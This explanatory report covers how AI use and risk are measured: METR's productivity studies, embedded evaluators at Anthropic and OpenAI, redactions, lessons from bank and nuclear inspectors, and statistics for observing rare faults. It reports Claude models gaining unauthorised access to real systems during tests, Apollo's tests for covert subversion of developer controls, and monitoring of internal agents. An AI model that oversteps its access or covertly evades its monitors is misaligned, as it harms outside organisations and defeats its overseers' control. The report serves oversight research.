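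Respondents also thought AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around when the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the results do not contradict each other. But only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

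Estimates based on transcripts can be even more inflated than people's own estimates. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher collected 5,305 transcripts from seven colleagues who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time each person spent gave time-savings factors of 1.5 to 13.

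When the researcher asked several of these colleagues how much faster they had been, they all gave lower numbers than the transcript estimates. METR treats the transcript figures as a rough upper limit for several reasons. The language model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it could not detect when someone undid the work in a later session. The transcripts also covered only tasks for which people had chosen to use AI, and some of those tasks were not worth much. In a sample of one person's work, tasks that the person would not have done without AI accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated time needed to do all the work without it.

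The method may also miscount the time people spent. It adds up ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message. If a developer types a request at 10:05, reads the resulting code for half an hour and replies at 10:35, the method would count only 20 minutes. It could also count ten minutes for a message that took one minute. Someone watching the developer, or a screen recording, would give a better figure for the time spent, but how long the work would have taken without AI would still be a guess.

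Records from many workplaces can reveal effects that an individual would find hard to see. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies. They compared how work changed at companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, developers produced about 30 percent more code, but the amount of completed software did not increase by a statistically significant amount. The average time to review and merge a change rose from 7 to 10.5 days.

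A developer may say that AI has made her faster and be right about her own part of the work, even if her changes are then delayed waiting for a colleague to review them. An observer who followed one change from the first request to its release could see both the faster coding and the delay, but would need a lot of time to find out whether such delays were typical.

### What can a few cases show?

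These studies covered eleven clinics, one hospital system, a few office fridges and sixteen developers, which cannot represent everyone who uses AI. The hosts also agreed to let researchers in, and a hospital embarrassed by its AI system would be less likely to invite an anthropologist for two years. Google, Duke and Anthropic were all involved in the systems they were studying.

Researchers also decide which episodes to describe. Anthropic recounts the memorable onion contract but does not report how many ordinary orders the shop handled without trouble, so readers can't tell how often it made such mistakes. Similarly, a doctor's sceptical reply to a nurse could have been exceptional or routine.

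Ethnographers reply that they are trying to explain how something goes wrong, which requires a different sample from counting how often it does. A researcher counting failures should choose clinics at random, but one trying to explain them might deliberately choose one clinic with a darkened room and one without, or keep looking for a case that contradicts her explanation. She would learn little about the cause from a hundred more clinics with equally bright rooms.

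Simple arithmetic supports part of this reply. If a problem affects one clinic in five, eleven randomly chosen clinics have a 91 percent chance of including at least one with the problem, so visiting them is a good way to discover it. But if three of the eleven have it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 61 percent, so the ministry could not use the visits to estimate how many clinics need new blinds. The researchers would probably miss a problem that affects one clinic in fifty, since they would have only a 20 percent chance of visiting an affected clinic. Clinics that volunteer may differ from the rest, which makes these calculations less reliable.

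The reply is a convincing defence of small samples, but it does not show that any particular explanation is true. In METR's trial, the developers who said AI had encouraged them to take on more than the original task required slowed down less than the others. This is evidence against the plausible suspicion that such extra work made developers look slow, though it relies on what they said about themselves.

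Duke could test the explanation from its fieldwork in a similar way. If the nurses' persuasion matters, patients should receive treatment sooner when a nurse calls the doctor than when the same warning only appears on a screen. The hospital would have to vary how it delivered the warnings, perhaps by ward or by week, because nurses probably call first about the patients who worry them most. The software already tracks treatment, so the log could supply the times. The hospital could use the ethnographers' notes to decide which part of the nurses' work to vary.

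## What can evaluators placed inside AI companies see and report?

Duke's ethnographers could follow a warning from a nurse's screen to a doctor because the hospital used its AI system on site. Much of what the newest AI models do happens inside the companies that train them, where staff use unreleased models for their own research. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few outside evaluators study that work from inside the companies.

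### How the schemes began

Before 2026, outside researchers mostly tested a model shortly before its release or reviewed documents the company sent them. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with four AI developers, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report* in May. METR's published list of partnerships also includes a March project that probed Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents.

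On 12 September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". On 18 September, a group of evaluators published the open letter that objects to evaluators who have other commercial ties to a laboratory.

The negotiations were difficult. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow reviewers to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and any limits on their access. Anthropic announced its scheme the next day.

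Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do a narrow investigation and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. The top tier adds employee-level access, and six METR employees are the only people in it.

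Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's material. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share the architecture when the stakes are high enough.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and separately assess whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR's work will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

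Transluce will check whether the safety evaluations OpenAI runs after training are good enough. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

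The table compares these newer terms with those of METR's other recent work at Anthropic.

| Work | Access | Publication | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Included ten working days' use of the model | In Anthropic's system card | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| METR's review of 20 October | One internal risk report | Anthropic could veto it | Any part |
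| METR's assessment of 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR could freely share its main conclusions | Any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk staff | Anthropic has no veto | Information in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions, and approved staff | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |

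Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no payment for its work and gets its money from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

### What Apollo will try to establish

Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to get around its developers' controls. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, the claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

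The third claim, about what models do in actual work, is hard to confirm. In the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. A flagged session could prove the claim false. To show that the claim is probably true, Apollo would also need to estimate how much the monitors miss. METR's separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring could help, but its scope was still under discussion when the agreements became public.

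### A review of one document

METR's two main assessments of Anthropic that autumn used very different amounts of evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal risk report from August, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

In the section the evaluators reviewed, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, is unlikely. The argument rests on eight claims, the first being that Anthropic's models probably have no strong covert capabilities. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Readers can judge whether the claims support the conclusion. The report also describes how Anthropic monitors its internal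 agents, but readers cannot check whether the monitoring works without seeing the transcripts.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the risk report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do this work before Anthropic announced its embedding scheme.

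### Eleven weeks of internal data

The second assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it provides little evidence about misbehaviour. It also began before the embedding scheme, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), calls the two separate. The assessment is still the best published example of what deep access to an AI company can add.

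METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. Two Anthropic researchers met them frequently and ran analyses for them. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

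METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

The internal test scores clearly changed this estimate. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier figure of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the release of Claude Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting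 change of pace.

In interviews, employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions. A benchmark score cannot distinguish assistance from autonomous work, although the difference matters for predicting when a company could do without human researchers. The interviews followed a scope agreed in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

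METR looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might slow progress over the next year. It found no evidence of serious ones, but its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. A team that stopped after the first set of documents might have published a different answer.

### The public and private risk reports

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its internal writing. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be more than twofold.

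METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nothing in the public report was necessarily false, but readers would have had more confidence in the lower figure than Anthropic did. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

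The difference also affected METR's assessment of the company's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Twelve times as productive, 1.9 times the growth

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure than METR did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model believed, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR took these numbers from interviews and informal Slack polls, and treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had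 put little effort into their answers.

The sixteen developers in METR's 2025 trial also overestimated how much AI helped them. But the employees could still be right about their own work, because their estimate and the 1.9 measure different things.

An employee's estimate of how much AI speeds up their work covers that person's tasks, but a company's progress also depends on work that AI does not speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast. That half then takes about 4 hours and the other half still takes 50, so the project is about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI made 90 percent of the work 12 times as fast, the project would be less than six times as fast. Some steps, such as waiting for a training run to finish, may not get shorter when a researcher writes code faster.

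The numbers also have different baselines. Employees compared working with AI to working without it. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 with their growth before then, when staff were already using AI. If AI had made research 1.3 times as fast in the earlier period and 2.5 times as fast now (both invented figures), the growth rate would have risen by a factor of about 1.9.

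Finally, faster research may not raise test scores proportionally, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. METR had expected such diminishing returns, so it considered a large acceleration surprising.

The 1.9 estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The index behind these figures covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

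METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic's growth would still have risen to nearly 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

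McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He also argues that the information is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but commercial sensitivity would apply equally to embarrassing evidence. Someone who has not seen the evidence cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

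The redacted evidence may not be more convincing than what METR published. thezvi believes METR was hinting at a stronger case than it was allowed to make. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. It removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, although it could not block that report's main conclusions. This is probably because the October review commented on one document and contained few secrets, while the November assessment was based on training data and contained many. The number of redactions in a report is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom its evaluators had.

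The embedded team has better terms because Anthropic can remove only information in predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive. If the categories include those details, another assessment of research speed could disclose almost as little as the one in November.

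Governments could obtain evidence that evaluators don't have permission to publish. thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claims that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over such evidence, though usually long after the events.

### Transcripts that Anthropic had missed

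Preparing for an outside evaluator can also reveal misbehaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given them access. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts.

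That search missed some transcripts of tests in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and judged only the same four incidents to be serious. This result is much more reassuring than that of the first search, although Claude may share the blind spots of the models whose transcripts it reviewed.

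An outside request for a complete set of transcripts helped bring the fourth incident to light, because staff had to check which ones existed. METR did not find the incident, and nobody had to be stationed at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators can make such requests more often and without knowing in advance what to ask for. For example, one might notice a folder of test results that nobody had included in a search.

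### Resident examiners in banks

Capture is when an inspector's judgement drifts towards the interests of the organisation they inspect. It can happen without bribery, because an examiner who spends every day in a bank depends on its staff for explanations, gets to know them, and may hope to work there one day. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to such examiners, but admits the comparison is imperfect.

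In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* describes staff who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to disagree openly with their superiors. One employee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks on the job.

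The New York Fed assigned Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs in 2011 and fired her after seven months. She claimed it fired her for refusing to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. She had also secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

These cases show how capture can happen, but not whether a bank is safer with examiners than without them. Several economists have found evidence that supervision helps. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks of similar size that get different amounts of attention because supervisors focus on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. The banks that got more attention had safer loans and less volatile results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

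Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happened when supervision suddenly weakened. In 1983, a regional office that supervised savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners left instead of moving. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

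Both studies measured how much supervision banks received, so they don't show whether resident examiners do better than visiting ones. A resident examiner may learn more about a bank but also grow more sympathetic to it.

Findings can also depend on who does the inspecting. Some US state banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners lowered these banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Both groups judged the same banks, so the difference was unlikely to reflect the banks' condition. AI companies could rotate evaluators in a similar way to find out whether one is more lenient than another. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but a comparison would require a second organisation to examine the same questions at the same company.

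### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. It normally limits them to seven years at one site to protect their objectivity.

Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were stationed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in March 2002, when workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining of stainless steel was holding back the pressurised water. The previous autumn, NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced this decision. The agency's chairman disputed that conclusion.

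The people who allowed the delay worked at headquarters, not at the plant, so rotating the resident inspectors every few years would not have prevented it. Resident inspectors' routine work prevents problems that never make the news, so Davis-Besse doesn't show that they are useless. This benefit is hard to measure because every US plant has resident inspectors, leaving no similar plants without them for comparison.

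Examiners and nuclear inspectors also work for agencies that can demand documents, impose fines or order a plant to close. Embedded evaluators lack these powers. METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. Experts told Reuters they worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who does the reviews.

METR has shown no obvious sign of capture so far. In May 2026, it said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and in November it criticised the August report for understating acceleration. It depended on Anthropic for access both times. But the embedded team had only just started, and any capture that develops may show in the questions evaluators stop asking rather than in what they publish.

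### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Accenture has far closer business ties to Anthropic, the company it evaluates. Tom's Hardware reports that each company has committed at least $1 billion to working together. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators of advanced models include independence, which Clubic describes as owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

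With annual revenue of about $70 billion, Accenture can reasonably say that it does not depend on Anthropic as a company, but this is less true of the managers whose careers depend on the joint business. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture's independence matters less for now.

An experiment in India suggests that direct payment is a problem. In Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For some of the plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met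 the pollution limit, and the plants they inspected reduced their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. AI companies could copy all of the changes by paying into a shared fund that chooses the evaluators, which would cost little compared with a billion-dollar partnership.

Goodfire's independence is also open to question. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays a report by The Information, describes talks in the summer of 2026 about OpenAI buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its value in February. Anthropic had already invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire's managers decided that staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more. Goodfire may therefore hope for future business from OpenAI, whose training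 runs it is inspecting. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who would gain little from flattering results.

### Apollo's access to employees

Apollo faces tighter restrictions on talking to staff at OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

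Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The Hugging Face attack illustrates this, because some OpenAI staff had seen agents using the message board weeks before the people responsible for security incidents understood it. An evaluator who could read internal messages, or whom a worried engineer could approach in confidence, would have had a chance of hearing about it, while one limited to a list of approved contacts might not have.

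OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. For findings based on conversations, they can also ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming what they heard. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This gives readers some protection, because a published refusal would at least reveal that an employee had said something OpenAI was unwilling to confirm. But the procedure protects sources poorly. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a claim that only three people could have made, managers can easily guess who made it.

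Employees also have reason to be cautious. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says the leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier received a warning for sending the board a memo about security. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised internally did not lead to his departure, and that it disagrees with many of his claims. Whichever account is right, an employee who remembers the case may want written protection before talking to an evaluator. METR's proposal for private staff interviews would help if the company doesn't learn who said what.

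### Are six people enough?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. A small team with an employee's access receives an employee's volume of documents and could spend most of its time keeping up with them. He expects some things would go unreviewed, and he wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

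METR's own work supports his point about the workload. The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to answer questions about research speed alone. At that rate, six people could complete about eleven such assessments a year if they did nothing else. The long chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's August report contains more than a dozen claims and sub-claims, several of which could each justify a study of that size.

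Others in the same article are more favourable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the scheme as the kind of oversight people have been asking for, and Darin Fredde of Ridge Security expects outsiders to ask questions that internal teams have not considered. Krell himself would rather have the six evaluators than not.

More evaluators alone would not solve the problem. When JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its chief investment office, one US regulator had about 65 examiners on site. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed staff, who also supervised the bank, had recognised risks in that office and planned examinations that never took place.

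A small team therefore has to choose its subjects well. If Anthropic's six evaluators let the company propose subjects, they will probably examine the areas it already watches most closely. They could instead choose some subjects at random each month and publish a list of those they did not examine, which would reveal no trade secrets.

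## When is direct observation needed?

A hospital or an evaluator can usually pay for only a few weeks of observation. The chance of seeing a fault in that time depends largely on how often the fault occurs, and a short calculation can roughly estimate that chance in advance.

### The chance of seeing a fault

Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of sessions, so the chance that any one session is free of it is 1 − *p*. If sessions are independent, meaning that a fault in one does not make a fault in another more or less likely, the chance that *n* sessions are all free of it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing at least one fault is what remains:

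P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the invented hospital, where observers watch 500 sessions of the booking assistant. One person watching 40 sessions a day would need two and a half working weeks.

| | Fault A: unrequested cancellation | Fault B: patient misunderstands the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 10,000 sessions | 1 in 50 sessions |
| Cases to expect in 500 sessions | 0.05 | 10 |
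| Chance of at least one case | 4.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sessions needed for a 95% chance | about 30,000 | 149 |
| Days needed, at 40 sessions a day | about 750 | 4 |

The observers would usually see 4 to 16 cases of Fault B, none of which a reader could find in the transcripts. If they saw ten, the true rate could plausibly be about 1 to 4 percent, so they would have discovered the fault but would have only a rough estimate of its rate.

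For Fault A, the 4.9 percent is only the chance that an observer is present. She might still not notice the fault, because the command that cancels an appointment doesn't appear on the patient's screen. One observer would need about three working years to have a good chance of being present even once.

The formula also applies to faults that nobody has thought of. Watching 500 independent sessions gives a 95 percent chance of finding any particular fault that affects at least 0.6 percent of sessions, provided an observer would recognise it.

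### What a clean record shows

Suppose the observers finish their 500 sessions without seeing an unrequested cancellation. To find out how common the fault could still be, they can look for the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and we applied it earlier to the automated reviewer's false alarms. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the fault's rate is roughly 3/*n*. For 500 sessions that limit is 0.6 percent, or 600 unrequested cancellations a month, so the clean record is compatible with up to sixty times as many as the assistant actually makes.

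Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember this rule when they have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all survive an operation cannot rule out a death rate of 3 percent. The rule is an approximation that works for samples of more than about 30.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that works for other confidence levels. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, and the hospital's limit rises to 0.9 percent.

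The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects in patients of a particular age or sex. If 60 of the hospital's 500 patients were over 80 and none of them misunderstood a booking, the true rate for that age group could still be 5 percent.

A clean record is even weaker evidence if the observers would have missed some faults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients researchers studied and for how long. If observers notice only half of the faults that occur in front of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. In general it is 3/(*nd*), where *d* is the share they notice. For Fault A, *d* is close to zero for someone standing in the entrance hall, so her clean record is almost no evidence of how often that fault occurs.

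### Sites and convenient hours

Real sessions are rarely independent. Suppose the hospital has terminals at ten equally busy sites, and Fault B occurs at only one of them, where an old screen cuts off the last line of the confirmation. One in five patients at that site misunderstands the booking, so the overall rate is still one in 50.

Observers who spend all 500 sessions at one randomly chosen site have a 90 percent chance of seeing no cases and a 10 percent chance of seeing about 100. If they split the 500 sessions evenly, with 50 at each site, they are almost certain to see the fault and should see about ten cases. Under the first plan, the hospital will probably conclude that it has no problem.

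In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate how many independent sessions a sample is equivalent to. With *m* sessions at each site, they divide the total number of sessions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike sessions at the same site are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With 100 sessions at each of five sites and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 500 sessions are equivalent to only about 84 independent ones. A clean record would then put the upper limit near 3.6 percent.

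Observing only at convenient hours causes a different error. Suppose 60 percent of terminal sessions take place during office hours, when volunteers in the hall help patients and only 0.5 percent of patients misunderstand their bookings. In the evenings and at weekends, 4.25 percent do. The overall rate is still 2 percent, but observers who work office hours would expect 2.5 cases in 500 sessions instead of ten, and they have an 8 percent chance of seeing none. Watching more sessions at the same hours would estimate the office-hours rate more precisely but would not correct the error in the overall rate.

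To avoid both errors, the hospital can list every half-hour period at every site, including nights and weekends if the terminals are on, and choose the observers' shifts at random from that list. This still leaves out patients who use the assistant at home, and these patients may be younger or more used to booking online.

### Conditions that favour an observer

Fault B is a good subject for observers because the harm happens outside the software. Schwartz and Waters (2026) point out in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that a company's usage data can show logins but rarely shows how people fit a tool into their work or when they give up on it. Some use never reaches the employer's logs. Participants in workshops held by NIST, the US standards institute, said that staff who have an approved AI tool may still put some questions to another one through a personal account. A researcher on a ward might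 see a nurse take out her phone to do this.

An observer is also useful when nobody yet knows what kinds of failure to look for. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the report on those workshops, lists among the participants' concerns the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving automated reviewers an "other" category for sessions that fit none of the existing definitions. This helps with surprises that leave some trace in the transcript, but not with those that leave none, such as a patient walking to the wrong building.

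Records are worth checking independently if they have gaps or if the organisation that keeps them would benefit from omitting something. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Tuna captains almost never recorded the turtles they threw back, and only a second source revealed the omission. But an observer solves this problem only if the organisation cannot choose what she sees or veto what she reports.

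Finally, an observer who is present can find out why staff rely on an AI system or override it. Suppose the log shows that a receptionist rejects the assistant's proposals for the second site every Thursday. She may distrust the software, or she may know that the lift there is out of order on Thursdays and that her patients can't manage the stairs. The log doesn't record her reason, but an observer could ask her. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations with Claude, has the same limitation because it cannot definitively establish what a user intended.

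### Conditions that favour logs

The case for logs is clearest for rare faults in a busy system. Suppose an observer costs $400 a day, or $10 a session. She would have to watch 10,000 sessions, at a cost of $100,000, to expect to be present for one unrequested cancellation. With the automated reviewer described earlier, staff would spend about 50 hours a month checking alarms and would find eight such cancellations. At the same wage, that is about $310 per cancellation, plus the cost of running the reviewer.

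The same observer would find a case of Fault B for every $500. The hospital would be paying to understand the cause, so the benefit could extend beyond the one confused patient. If ten cases led it to redesign the confirmation and halve the number of mistakes, a single payment of $5,000 would spare 1,000 patients a month a trip to the wrong building. Most of this benefit comes from the first few cases. Once the observers keep seeing the same mistake for the same reason, the hospital should stop paying them to watch for it.

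Logs are also better when a system acts too fast for anyone to follow. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring at scale. Logs are better, too, for detecting harms too small to see in one session. If the assistant offered patients from one district appointments averaging four days later than everyone else's, an observer or a reader of single transcripts would probably miss this, but comparing all the bookings would reveal it.

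Logs often protect privacy better than observers do. Someone who confides in a therapy chatbot is unlikely to accept a researcher in the room, but might accept software that reports only totals. However, a stored transcript can expose far more than an observer's tally, and removing details from it can limit what analysts learn. The research on Clio describes this as a trade-off between privacy and granularity.

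Silent logging is better if people would change their behaviour in front of an observer, as hospital staff did when an auditor could see whether they cleaned their hands. It is also quicker to start. A workshop participant complained that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study exempt from full ethical review. By then, the hospital may have replaced the version of the assistant the researchers wanted to study.

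Some faults are both rare and invisible to the software. If one patient in 10,000 misreads the assistant's instructions about fasting and eats before an operation, an observer will probably never see it happen, and the transcript will look normal. The hospital would have to learn of it from the surgical staff, so it needs a good system for them to report such faults.

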